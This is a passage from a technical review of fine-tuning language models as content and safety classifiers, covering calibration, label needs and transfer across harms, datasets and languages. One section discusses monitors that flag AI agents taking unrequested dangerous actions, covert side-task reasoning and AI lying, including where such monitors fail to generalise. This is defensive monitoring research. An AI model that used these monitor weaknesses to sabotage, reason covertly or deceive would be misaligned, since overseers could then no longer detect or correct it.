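If a is positive, the adjustment doesn't change the order of the posts, so the AUC stays the same. If the adjustment removes most of the difference in loss between the two models, the fine-tuning mainly improved calibration.

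Suppose the parcel company tests both models on 1,000 posts. The prompted model matches the annotators' labels on 780 posts, or 810 with a better threshold, and the fine-tuned model matches them on 870. With the better threshold, the two models disagree on 100 posts. The annotators' labels match the fine-tuned model on 80 of these and the prompted model on 20, which accounts for the remaining gain of 60. The people who wrote the policy then judge the 100 posts without seeing any labels. They agree with the fine-tuned model on 55 and the prompted model on 45. By their judgment, only 10 of the 60 extra matches are better applications of the policy, and the other 50 reflect the annotators' habits. If the company wants to keep those habits, it could write them into the policy and test the prompt again.

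Published studies rarely report enough to do this. Antypas and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Machlovi and colleagues all report F1 without AUC for their main comparisons. Liu and colleagues show how much the scoring method can matter. They had a model give a first label, answer narrower questions such as whether the post contained a link, and then give a final label. Reading the score from these answers raised AUPRC from 0.77 to 0.89 and recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%, with no further training. The narrower questions may also have improved the model's judgement, but a developer who had fine-tuned the model at the same time would probably have attributed the gain to the training.

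### How many labels does fine-tuning need?

How much light fine-tuning adds depends on the model, the quality of the labels and the strength of the prompt. A small model with a bare prompt can improve with little data. For Llama 3 8B, 6,000 tweets were enough, and Meta's results suggest that a few hundred expert labels can be enough with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the same tweets gave only a small advantage over GPT-4o with labelled examples in its prompt, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. A full written policy in the prompt might have removed that advantage.

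Larger training sets can teach a model things it did not already know. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the full sets of correct labels, which were more than ten times larger, added about 10 points, while methods without human labels mostly gained nothing from the extra data. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* puts the larger sets at about 30,000 items and suggests that training on this scale teaches the model something new. OpenAI likewise reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading model.

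To find out how many labels it needs before fine-tuning beats its best prompt, a platform can fine-tune on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 labels and compare each version with the prompt on the same held-out posts. It should repeat the smaller runs with different random samples. If the fine-tuned model still does worse than the prompt at 1,000 labels and is improving slowly, more labels are probably not worth collecting.

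Labeling takes time as well as money. Liu and colleagues report that expert reviewers at Meta, once trained, produce a few hundred labels a week. At 300 a week, 600 labels take two weeks and 6,000 take 20. If the policy changes every few months, it could change before the larger set is finished, and the platform would then have to relabel at least the posts the change affects.

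## Does training on one kind of harm improve classification of another?

A platform that wants to detect a new kind of harm often has few labels for it but thousands for an older one. The parcel company, for example, might have 300 labelled threats to staff and 4,200 labelled scam messages. If fine-tuning on the scams also made a model better at recognising threats, the company could avoid months of labelling. The improvement would also be evidence that fine-tuning had drawn out what the model already knew about threats, because labels on scam messages contain almost no information about them.

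### An early test with Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues found early evidence of transfer in 2023, when Llama Guard did well on OpenAI's moderation test set even with its own six categories in the prompt. Switching to OpenAI's categories raised its AUPRC only from 0.837 to 0.847 (zero-shot), and adding examples raised it to 0.872 (few-shot). Most of what transferred was therefore probably a general ability to recognise unsafe requests.

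The boundaries between harms transferred less well. When the researchers asked about one category at a time, scores fell because flagging a harmful request under the wrong category now counted as a mistake. OpenAI's list has separate categories for hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, but Llama Guard was trained with all three in one category.

Inan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations. With 20% of the training data, it performed about as well as the original Llama 2 7B did with all of it. Llama 2 also had to learn the answer format, but that usually takes few examples, so it probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference in data. However, Llama Guard had already trained on about 10,500 labelled prompts and responses, so it needed fewer new labels but not fewer in total.

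### How much of the gain transfers?

Martin and Roger studied transfer more directly by training models on one classification task and testing them on others. They used these datasets:

| Dataset | Items | What the label records | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25,000 | Whether the review is positive or negative | Training |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | Whether a user wants help causing chemical harm | Training |
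| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Whether a user wants help causing cyber harm | Training |
| Agent transcripts | 4,000 | Whether an AI agent took a dangerous action nobody requested | Two settings for training, two for testing |
| Covert reasoning | 1,500 | Whether a model secretly worked on a maths problem while answering a biology question | Testing |

The models were Qwen3 8B, 32B and 235B. The researchers used one-token training with LoRA at rank 32, and gave each dataset its own question in the prompt.

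The *recovered share* is the gain from training on another domain divided by the gain from training on the target domain:

recovered share = (AUC after other-domain training − AUC before training) / (AUC after in-domain training − AUC before training)

Suppose an untrained model has an AUC of 0.80 on agent transcripts. Training on cyber harm raises it to 0.92, and training on agent transcripts raises it to 0.96. The recovered share is 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%.

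These AUCs are invented, but the 75% is a real result from Martin and Roger. Training a model only on users' requests for help with cyberattacks gave it 75% of the available improvement at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents. Training on chemical harm or film reviews, which are further from that task, gave less.

Small errors in AUC can change the recovered share substantially. In a related experiment, the 95% confidence intervals for AUC on agent transcripts were about 0.04 wide. An interval of that width around the invented 0.92 would put the share anywhere from 63% to 88%, even if the other two AUCs were exact. The share also doesn't account for how much data each kind of training used. The cyber dataset was more than ten times the size of the agent dataset, so the gain per cyber label was much less than three quarters of the gain per agent label.

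The in-domain figure isn't an upper limit either, because Martin and Roger trained on transcripts from two settings and tested on two others, so even the "in-domain" model had to generalise. However, they chose the learning rate that gave the best in-domain results on the test set, which may have made the recovered share look slightly too low.

### Why film reviews helped

Martin and Roger's explanation for the surprising gain from film reviews on covert reasoning, that the untrained model was poorly calibrated, needs some care, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the untrained model's log-odds were all too low by the same amount, correcting them would leave the AUC unchanged. The error must have varied from item to item. For example, the model might lean towards answering 0 on every text, but more strongly on long ones:

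| Text | Evidence of covert reasoning | Lean towards 0 | Total log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with hidden maths | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| Short, without hidden maths | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The innocent text gets the higher score. If training on film reviews removed the lean, the totals would be +1 and −1, and the model would rank the texts correctly without having learned anything about covert reasoning. This would still be elicitation, but it would draw out the model's existing ability to weigh evidence rather than any knowledge that film reviews and covert reasoning share.

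### Adding other-domain data to a small dataset

A platform with a few labels for a new harm can train on them together with the labels it has for another harm. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 8B on a fixed set of agent transcripts and added more and more cyber conversations. The model was still improving on both agent transcripts and covert reasoning even when the cyber data outnumbered the agent data 14 to 1.

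The parcel company's 4,200 scams and 300 threats are in the same ratio, so training on both sets might work better than training on the threats alone. But a model with more data also trains for more steps, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training on classification in general. Replacing the cyber conversations with the same number of film reviews would show how much of the improvement depends on the conversations' subject.

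### Gains in reasoning and summaries

Training Qwen3 8B only on one-token labels for cyber harm also improved its classification when it reasoned before scoring, raising its AUC from 0.84 to 0.94, even though the training included no examples of reasoning.

Martin and Roger looked for the source of such gains by sampling eight chains of reasoning for each transcript. Before training, the model mentioned an agent's hidden side task in only some of the eight. After training, it mentioned the task in nearly all of them, and it was more likely to give a high score when it did. Scores for innocent transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold of 50. Since the untrained model sometimes found the side task, training seems to have made an existing ability more reliable.

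Martin and Roger asked models to summarise transcripts in which an agent had done something dangerous, and to pay particular attention to side tasks and sabotage. Training on agent transcripts made the summaries more likely to mention the dangerous action and more likely to describe it as suspicious. Training on cyber harm made the summaries no more likely to mention the action, but more likely to describe it as suspicious when they did. So, at least in summaries, training on cyber harm changed how the model judged dangerous actions but not how often it detected them.

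### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the reasoning itself, so it might do better than one-token training when the model reasons. Martin and Roger sampled eight scored answers for each agent transcript and rewarded those with scores on the correct side of 50. They skipped transcripts where all eight answers were right or all were wrong.

One-token training and reinforcement learning gave similar results when the models reasoned before scoring. The best model had one-token training, then reinforcement learning on the same transcripts. The researchers did little to tune the reinforcement learning and don't present one-token training as a replacement for it. Their reward may also have put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, because it treated scores of 51 and 99 as equally good for a harmful transcript, while AUC depends on how the scores rank.

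Since reasoning improves the labels and one-token training improves the reasoning, a model can also train on its own labels:

1. Have the model reason about each unlabelled transcript and give it a label.
2. Use one-token training to teach the model those labels.
3. Label the transcripts again with the improved model, and repeat.

After five rounds, the model performed almost as well as one trained on the true labels. This would be very useful for a platform with many posts and no reviewers. However, the loop can only strengthen distinctions that the model's reasoning already gets right more often than not. If the model consistently gets a policy wrong, each round will train it on the same mistake. This happened to other methods without human labels when they had to detect a less obvious kind of incivility.

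### When the model learns the wrong question

Martin and Roger found two ways in which training on a single task makes a model worse at following its prompt. In the first, which they call *overflowing*, a model trained on cyber harm began to flag requests about chemical harm and misinformation, although the prompt still covered only cyberattacks. In the second, *sticking*, they gave a harm classifier conversations like those in its training data but changed the question to "is the user French?", and it kept answering yes for the harmful ones. The same model had answered this question correctly before training.

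Both failures make sense given what a model can and can't learn from the training data. Suppose the training set contains cyberattack requests and harmless requests, each paired with the question "Is this a cyberattack?". The table shows the answers three possible rules would give, where 1 means yes. The last column assumes the user isn't French.

| Rule the model might learn | Training: cyberattack request | Training: harmless request | New: request for a poison, same question | New: cyberattack request, "Is the user French?" |
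|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer questions about harm by flagging any harm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag any harm, whatever the question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules fit the training data perfectly, so the loss does not favor the first over the other two. The second rule produces overflowing, and the third produces both overflowing and sticking. Sticking did not appear in the main transfer tests because agent transcripts look very different from cyber conversations. The risk of sticking is greater when a platform reuses a classifier to enforce another content rule on the same kind of posts.

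### Repairing the failures with instruction training

Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. It probably corrected them by penalising any habit of ignoring the prompt, since a model with that habit can't answer varied instructions well. Most of the classification gain may have remained because the general training data contains little that contradicts the harm labels.

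The order of training affects the classification gain. In one experiment, Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models on 3,000 agent transcripts and 200,000 instructions with answers averaging 4,000 tokens. Each model wrote its own answers so that the instruction training would not also teach it a new style. Shuffling the two datasets together weakened the gain, while training on the transcripts first and the instructions second preserved it at all three model sizes.

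Shuffling works poorly because the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a batch. A batch of 64 shuffled examples contains about one transcript, which contributes one label token, and 63 instructions, which contribute about 252,000 tokens, so the label gets about 1/252,000 of the weight. In a batch of 64 transcripts, each label gets 1/64 of the weight, nearly 4,000 times as much. Training on the transcripts first keeps the two kinds of example in separate batches. Multiplying the loss on each label by 125 also helped.

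These results suggest that a developer could make classification training one stage in the training of a general assistant, and may not need a specialised guard model. In a separate check, training Qwen3 8B on about 42,000 cyber conversations barely changed its scores on tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

### Teaching the difference between harms

Including examples on which the three rules disagree can also prevent overflowing. Llama Guard's training did this by removing the category that an example violated and changing the label to "safe". Contradictory example training applies the same idea to whole policies.

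Calvi and colleagues built their model, Shieldstral, around such contrasts. They paired the same harmful text with a question about the harm it contained, with the answer "yes", and a question about a related harm it did not contain, with the answer "no". They also had a language model rewrite harmless texts to contain one kind of harm but not a closely related one. They then tested Shieldstral on a separately designed list of 52 harms. In this test, every text that lacked the harm in question contained a related one, so flagging it counted as overflowing.

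The table gives F1 and recall as percentages on the validation set. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Items with a related harm wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Public datasets | 61.1 | 46.0 | about 8% |
| Public datasets and generated contrasts | 84.4 | 95.0 | about 50% |
| Blend of models | 88.7 | 85.7 | about 12% |

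Training on the generated contrasts raised F1 by 23 points but seems to have made overflowing worse. The model found nearly all the violations but wrongly flagged about half of the related harms. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers blended this model's weights with those of the model trained on public data, along with a small share of the weights of a general instruction-following model. Blending in the instruction-following model alone barely changed the results, so most of the improvement came from the public-data model. A higher F1 on unfamiliar categories therefore doesn't alone show that a model has learned to tell harms apart.

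### Does transfer prove shared knowledge?

The 75% result suggests that a model uses some of the same latent safety knowledge to classify cyberattack requests and AI agents' actions. But the model might also have improved because it learned to flag anything bad, its scores became better calibrated, or the datasets were similar in style.

There is good evidence for a habit of flagging anything bad. Overflowing is an example of it, and a model with this habit would do well on agent transcripts, where the only bad thing is usually the dangerous action. The summaries also support this explanation, since cyber training made the model more willing to call an action suspicious without making it notice more. The habit still relies on latent knowledge, because the model has to recognise what is bad in an unfamiliar setting, but this takes only a broad idea of badness, not a detailed understanding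 of each harm.

If this explanation is right, transfer should be strongest for harms that look bad on the surface and weakest for those that depend on a particular rule. An experiment in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives this some support. The researchers removed four topics from the training data of an 86-million-parameter classifier and tested it on those topics.

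| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

A request to reproduce a song looks harmless to anyone who isn't thinking about copyright. The other three results are less impressive than they look. The training data still included a separate category for harmful misinformation, so disinformation was hardly a new topic. Only unsafe prompts have a topic in this dataset, so the scores for each topic may not include any harmless prompts. In that case, a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%, and the drop for copyright would be a fall in recall from about 77% to 45%.

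A general habit doesn't explain why cyber harm transferred better than chemical harm, which is at least as serious. Shared style doesn't either. Martin and Roger generated both datasets with the same method and format, so if style were responsible, the two should have transferred about equally well. The agent transcripts are long series of messages and actions, so they also look quite different from both datasets.

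Training on cyber harm may have helped more because the agents were also doing coding and computing tasks. Another possible reason is that the cyber prompt requires the model to judge what a user is trying to do, in order to separate attacks from defence, education and authorised work. The chemical prompt mostly lists topics, such as producing certain banned chemicals. Judging intentions may be better preparation for deciding whether an agent did something it shouldn't have. Training on chemistry requests that also require judging intent would help to separate these explanations.

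Format can matter a lot even when the harm stays the same. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases as requests, responses, conversations and logs of one or more AI agents. Training a small guard model on all these versions raised its F1 by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, but barely changed its results on ordinary requests and responses. The model could already recognise many harms in ordinary requests, so much of the gain probably came from learning to use that knowledge elsewhere.

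Better calibration may also explain some of that gain. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell by 35 points, and Pham and colleagues measured F1, which can rise just because scores cross a threshold. Calibration is a weaker explanation for Martin and Roger's results because they used AUC, though errors that vary between items can still affect AUC.

### A case where transfer mostly failed

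The strongest evidence against broad transfer comes from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which Roger also worked on. The researchers used a very similar method, with LoRA and a one-token answer, to fine-tune Gemma 3 models to judge whether an AI had lied in a transcript. They trained the models on half of the types of lie in their data and tested them on the other half.

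Fine-tuning raised AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but AUC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. If the models had also started at 0.60 on those other types, the gain there would be 29% to 43% of the gain on the trained types. The true share was probably lower, because the fine-tuned detectors barely beat a prompt on new types of lie. Larger models with only a prompt often did better than the fine-tuned ones.

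Transfer depended on how similar the lies looked. Training on cases where a model falsely claimed it couldn't work with pictures made of text characters helped with cases where it pretended to be bad at chess, since both involve claims of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with lies told during role-play. Combining more types of lie in the training data did not improve transfer either.

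Lies may be an unusually hard case, because a detector has to work out what the model believed, which the transcript may not show, and because the labels were uncertain. A second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. But Hopkins and colleagues warn that other safety classifiers could have the same problem. Their results make it harder to treat the 75% as typical, because very similar training produced much less transfer on another task.

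### What the model brings to the training

Transfer also depends on what the model could do before the safety training. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained small classifiers on about 467,000 examples, mostly about safety and personal data. Two had not previously been trained to follow lists of labels, while a third started from a general classifier that had. They then tested all three on tasks outside safety. The figures show accuracy as a percentage.

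| Model | Positive or negative opinion | Intent of a bank customer's message |
|---|---|---|
| General classifier before safety training | 86 | 70 |
| Same classifier after safety training | 74 | 59 |
| First classifier built for safety | 62 | 8 |
| Second classifier built for safety | 50 | 1 |

Random guessing would score 50% on the first task and about 1% on the second, which has 77 possible answers. Training on the safety data did not enable the two specialised classifiers to apply new labels, and it weakened that ability in the general classifier. This is consistent with the view that safety training draws on existing abilities when it transfers, although the general classifier was also larger and built on a different model.

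It is difficult to establish that a harm is new to a model. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) points out that publicly available models have already been trained on vast safety datasets, so it trains its own monitors on a deliberately restricted set. In Martin and Roger's experiments, "unseen" means only that a task was missing from the fine-tuning data, and Qwen3 may have learned about misbehaving AI agents before fine-tuning. This isn't a problem if the aim is to elicit latent knowledge, but it means we can't use the 75% figure to predict transfer to a harm the model has never encountered.

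The evidence for transfer is also narrow. Martin and Roger ran nearly all their experiments on one model family, training on two kinds of harm and testing on two monitoring tasks. In preliminary tests on gpt-oss-20b, one-token classification improved a lot from a starting point near or below chance, but gains were small and inconsistent when the model reasoned. The cyber and chemical conversations were synthetic, and the prompts that generated them asked for clear cases without grey areas, whereas few of the posts that reach a platform's human reviewers are that clear.

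The parcel company could check for most of these problems with a few hundred labelled messages:

1. Compare three models on the same held-out threats and complaints: one with only a good prompt, one fine-tuned on scams, and one fine-tuned on the company's own threats. Use AUC to calculate the recovered share.
2. Ask the scam-trained model whether each of 100 scam messages contains a threat. If it says yes much more often than the prompted model does, and reviewers disagree, it is overflowing.
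3. Ask it an unrelated question about the same 100 messages, such as whether they mention a date. If its accuracy has fallen since training, it is sticking.
4. Repeat the first test after fine-tuning on an equal number of film reviews. If that helps as much as the scams did, the gain has little to do with harm.

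## Do the gains survive a change of dataset, platform or language?

A platform may have labelled examples of the harm it wants to detect, but from a different source. Suppose the parcel company has trained a classifier on threats sent by email and now wants to use it to find threats in replies to its social media posts. The replies are shorter, they use different slang, and another team labelled them. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with hate speech, because it has many public datasets and they can train a model on some and test it on others.

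### Why scores fall when the harm stays the same

Definitions of hate speech differ even among organisations that agree on the basics. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares ten from platforms, international bodies and civil society groups. All of them involve hostility towards people because of a characteristic such as race or religion. But the United Nations definition covers merely pejorative language, while the one from the group Rights for Peace requires incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

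People who build datasets also choose what counts as a violation. Suppose someone posts, "Whoever runs this bloody courier firm is an idiot." Annotators would label it 1 if their guidelines counted any insult or swear word as a violation, and 0 if they counted only attacks on protected groups. A classifier that reads only the post has to give it the same label both times, so it will be wrong on one of the two datasets. If each dataset has 1,000 posts, including 200 like this one, then regardless of its knowledge of harm, the classifier can label at most 1,800 of the 2,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 90%.

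The share of harmful posts also affects the score. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) uses sixteen datasets in which between 6% and 83% of posts count as hateful, partly because it merged "offensive" into "hateful" where a dataset had both labels. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest in every dataset would have an F1 for the hateful class of 0.88 where 83% of posts are hateful and 0.48 where 6% are, though its AUC could be the same on both.

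Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of a new dataset from that of a new language. They fine-tuned mBERT, an older multilingual encoder, on the English tweets in OLID and tested it on MLMA, a dataset in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. They attribute this loss of 0.364 to the dataset, and further losses of 0.065 on French and 0.177 on Arabic to language.

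Different definitions of offensive content probably explain much of the dataset effect. The people who built MLMA searched for words about identity, and its labels cover a lot of indirect hostility without swearing, whereas OLID's annotators concentrated on direct insults and profanity. About 88% of the English test posts in MLMA count as offensive. A classifier that flagged every post would have a macro-F1 of 0.47, slightly better than the trained model. The same is true for French (0.44) and Arabic (0.42). The model was therefore probably flagging far too few posts, and a lower threshold might have recovered some of the loss. The subtraction also counts every other difference between the English and Arabic posts, including their share of offensive content, as an effect of language.

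### Leaving one dataset out

*From Specialization to Generalization* reports a much larger test. The researchers turned 36 English datasets on hate speech and related abuse into short-answer questions, then used LoRA to train Qwen3 4B on nearly 650,000 examples, producing a model they call HIPPO. They then trained nine more versions, each without one of the nine test datasets, and tested each version on the dataset left out of its training.

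The best-known result comes from AMI18, a misogyny-detection dataset of tweets. Macro-F1 was 59.8% with a zero-shot prompt, 78.4% after training on everything except AMI18, and 81.0% after training that included it. The model therefore got 88% of the gain without any AMI18 labels. Results on most of the other tasks were less encouraging. The table groups all 17 tasks and gives average scores as percentages, mostly macro-F1.

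| Task | Number of tasks | Zero-shot | Dataset left out | Dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post hateful, offensive or misogynous? | 5 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Which kind of abuse is it, or whom does it target? | 7 | 40.0 | 52.2 | 67.9 |
| Does it have a specific target? | 3 | 56.5 | 46.5 | 66.3 |
| Rewrite toxic text or mark the toxic words | 2 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 64.6 |
| All tasks | 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

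Training on the other datasets beat the zero-shot prompt on 11 of the 17 tasks, but on average it gave only 30% of the gain from training that also included the target dataset. For the five basic yes-or-no questions, it gave 54%.

The model may have done so well on AMI18 when it was left out of training because the training data still covered its subject through EDOS, a sexism dataset drawn from Reddit and Gab. The two datasets also have similar categories, such as "discredit" in AMI18 and "derogation" in EDOS. A model trained on both datasets confused such categories less often than models trained on either one alone.

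The opposite happened with questions about whether a post has a specific target. HatEval's guidelines count a post as targeted only if it attacks an individual, while other datasets also count groups. About half of HatEval's training posts are targeted, compared with 85% or more in the other two datasets. On each of the three, a model trained without that dataset did worse than zero-shot prompting, presumably because it had learned a different meaning of "targeted".

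Conflict between datasets does not fully explain the poor results, though. On three tasks, including two of those about targets, even the full version of HIPPO did worse than the zero-shot prompt. Models trained on those datasets alone did even worse, so the cause may be uneven classes or differences between a dataset's own training and test posts.

The comparison also favours training because the zero-shot prompts contained neither definitions nor annotation guidelines. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts might exist, and one that explained HatEval's unusual rule might have improved the score without any training. Some of the gain in macro-F1 may also come from a threshold shift.

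HIPPO's fine-tuning is light only in the share of weights it changes. Even the version trained without Jigsaw, the largest dataset, used about 490,000 examples. That is enough to teach a model a good deal about hate speech, so HIPPO's gains on datasets left out of training are good evidence of transfer but weak evidence that Qwen3 already had the knowledge.

### Training on a single dataset

Few platforms have 36 datasets, and with only one, the gains may not carry over at all. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this for models that read both images and text. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL 7B to answer "benign" or "hateful" and tested it on memes from other datasets. The table gives AUC as a percentage. For the middle column, they trained on HarMeme for the Hateful Memes test and on Hateful Memes for the other two.

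| Test dataset | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on another dataset | Fine-tuned on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 71.9 | 71.1 | 86.3 |
| HarMeme | 64.8 | 63.0 | 91.8 |
| MAMI | 76.2 | 71.1 | 82.6 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot when the training and test memes came from the same dataset, but slightly hurt performance when they came from different ones. Changing the dataset also changed the subject, since Hateful Memes covers attacks based on race, sex and religion, HarMeme covers political memes about COVID, and MAMI covers misogyny. Memes also depend on current events, so a model may need facts that an older dataset doesn't contain.

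Mei and colleagues then trained the model to place similar memes with the same label close together in its internal representations. They classified each new meme by a vote over the labels of the memes most similar to it. After training on Hateful Memes, this method reached an AUC of 88.8% on HarMeme, compared with 64.5% for the same model's ordinary one-word answer.

The memes used for voting came from HarMeme's own training set, so the method had access to HarMeme's conventions. But putting four HarMeme examples in the ordinary fine-tuned model's prompt gave only 67.2%. Voting still reached 84.9% when the researchers froze the original model's weights and trained only a small network on top. Much of the information needed to separate these memes was therefore already in the model's hidden states. The boundary between hateful and harmless failed to transfer, as with the probes that performed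 much worse on new datasets.

The choice of model also affects transfer. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) studied hate speech that relies on hints, sarcasm or coded terms. They compared ordinary language models with embedding models, which are trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They trained both kinds on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a set of tweets from American extremist groups. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

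| Test dataset | Qwen3 8B, trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus | NV-Embed, trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus | NV-Embed, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 77.0 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| SBIC (Reddit and Twitter posts) | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| DynaHate (posts written to fool a classifier) | 56.7 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minorities) | 71.4 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

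NV-Embed has about 7 billion parameters, so its advantage over Qwen3 doesn't come from size. Its earlier training to group texts by meaning may have made it less dependent on the wording of the tweets, though the two models' fine-tuning settings also differed. On ToxiGen it scored within 2 points of a version trained on that dataset, but on DynaHate the gap was 18 points, so a good result on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence of how well the model will do on another.

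Girón and colleagues' results also vary widely with the training dataset. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on one of three datasets and tested it on the others. From their figures, one can calculate the gain in AUC over a zero-shot prompt from training on a different dataset, as a share of the gain from training on the target dataset itself. Training on Measuring Hate Speech, a large dataset that defines hate speech broadly, gave 69% of the gain on HateXplain and 57% on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Training on Stormfront gave only 5% of the gain on Measuring Hate Speech.

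### Asking about the parts of the definition

Instead of asking whether a post is hate speech, Girón and colleagues ask about the features that definitions have in common. Their method, xList-Hate, has three steps:

1. Ask the model ten yes-or-no questions about the post in separate prompts. For example, does it contain a slur, dehumanise a group, or threaten harm? Does the writer endorse the message or only quote it?
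2. Record the answers as ten ones and zeros.
3. Use labelled posts to fit a decision tree, a set of simple rules that combines the answers into a score.

Each prompt explains its question and gives a few examples, but never asks for the final label. One path through a tree covers posts that contain a slur the writer endorses and dehumanising language, but no threat of harm or blame for society's problems. Of the training posts on that path, 60% were labelled "hateful", so a new post with the same answers gets a score of 0.60.

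The model's answers draw on what it has learned about slurs and threats, while the tree is fitted to the dataset's conventions. Another platform that treats quoted slurs differently can therefore keep the model's answers and refit the tree in moments.

The researchers tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For every model with at least 3 billion parameters, the checklist had a higher AUC than a zero-shot prompt on every unfamiliar dataset, apart from one result for Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 24B, the checklist raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.82 to 0.92 on Stormfront.

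Several things besides the checklist may have contributed to these gains. The zero-shot baseline had no explanations, no examples and no decision tree fitted to thousands of labels. The researchers also read its score after the model had written a justification, which can lower AUC. A single prompt with the same explanations and examples would be a fairer comparison, and would need one call to the model per post instead of ten.

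Fine-tuning is a harder baseline to beat. The table gives AUC averaged over the eight models.

| Training dataset | Checklist, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuning, same dataset | Fine-tuning, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuned models lost more of their original score on unfamiliar datasets, but they had started with higher scores. The checklist had the higher average AUC on these datasets in 8 of 24 comparisons, none of them with models trained on Measuring Hate Speech. The smallest model lowered the checklist's averages because its answers were often close to random guesses. The fine-tuning averages were lowered by one failed transfer, in which Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain fell to 0.66 on other datasets.

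Girón and colleagues emphasise *relative AUC*, which is the score on a new dataset divided by the score on the original one. The checklist usually does better on this measure, but a low original score inflates the ratio. The highest relative AUC in the study, 194%, belongs to a small encoder that scored 0.15 on its own dataset and 0.29 on the others, both below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Platforms should care about a classifier's score on their own posts rather than this ratio.

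The checklist has a clearer advantage when people dispute a label, because a reviewer can see which answer led to the decision. In one example, annotators labelled a song lyric with slurs and violence as hateful, but the model judged that the writer was quoting it, so the tree classified it as not hateful. In another, annotators labelled a post with a racial slur and a demeaning stereotype as not hateful, which Girón and colleagues call a clear mistake. But the annotators may have read the slur as slang used within a group, and the post alone doesn't show whether it was.

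### What happens in another language?

HIPPO was also tested on posts in other languages, with the instructions kept in English. After full training on English data, the model performed worse than with the zero-shot prompt, both on classification datasets and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that each check a particular ability. But a version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset, at most 36,000 in total, roughly matched the zero-shot prompt on classification and generally beat it on HateCheck.

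The fully trained model was nearly perfect on harmless test cases in every language but often missed slurs, and it did worst in Arabic and Hindi. It probably flagged too little in languages whose abusive words were missing from its training data. A small amount of English training may help a model use what it learned about hate in other languages, while a large amount makes it rely on English vocabulary. This would fit the distinction between elicitation and teaching, although the researchers tested only two amounts of data.

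Dang and colleagues got a better result by training on several languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 14B on seven datasets in English, German and Vietnamese. Macro-F1 rose from 67.4% to 76.6% on test posts from those datasets. On nine other datasets it rose from 67.6% to 75.3%, so most of the gain carried over. On Spanish, which was not in the training data, it rose from 43.7% to 61.3%. BERT, a much smaller encoder, reached only 45.2% on Spanish after training on the same seven datasets.

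Part of the Spanish gain came from fewer false alarms. In one Spanish dataset, only 6% of posts are hateful, but the original model mislabeled 67% of them all, so at least 60% of all posts were harmless ones that it flagged. After training, the model mislabeled 40%. Dang and colleagues set the threshold for flagging a post at the model's average probability of hate, which can flag far too many posts when hate is rare.

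Training on seven datasets did not help everywhere. On AHSD, an English dataset in which 83% of posts are labeled hateful, macro-F1 fell from 84.9% to 74.9%. The original model's criteria for hate happened to match that dataset's broad labels better than the trained model's did.

A platform can also collect a few labels in the new language. Ren and colleagues continued training their English model on 500 posts from MLMA, which raised macro-F1 from 0.37 to 0.61 in French and from 0.25 to 0.68 in Arabic. But the score on the original English dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.53 after the French training and to 0.66 after the Arabic training. When they used larger samples of the new posts and mixed in some or all of the original data, the English score fell by only 0.03 to 0.04.

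### Has the model already seen the test?

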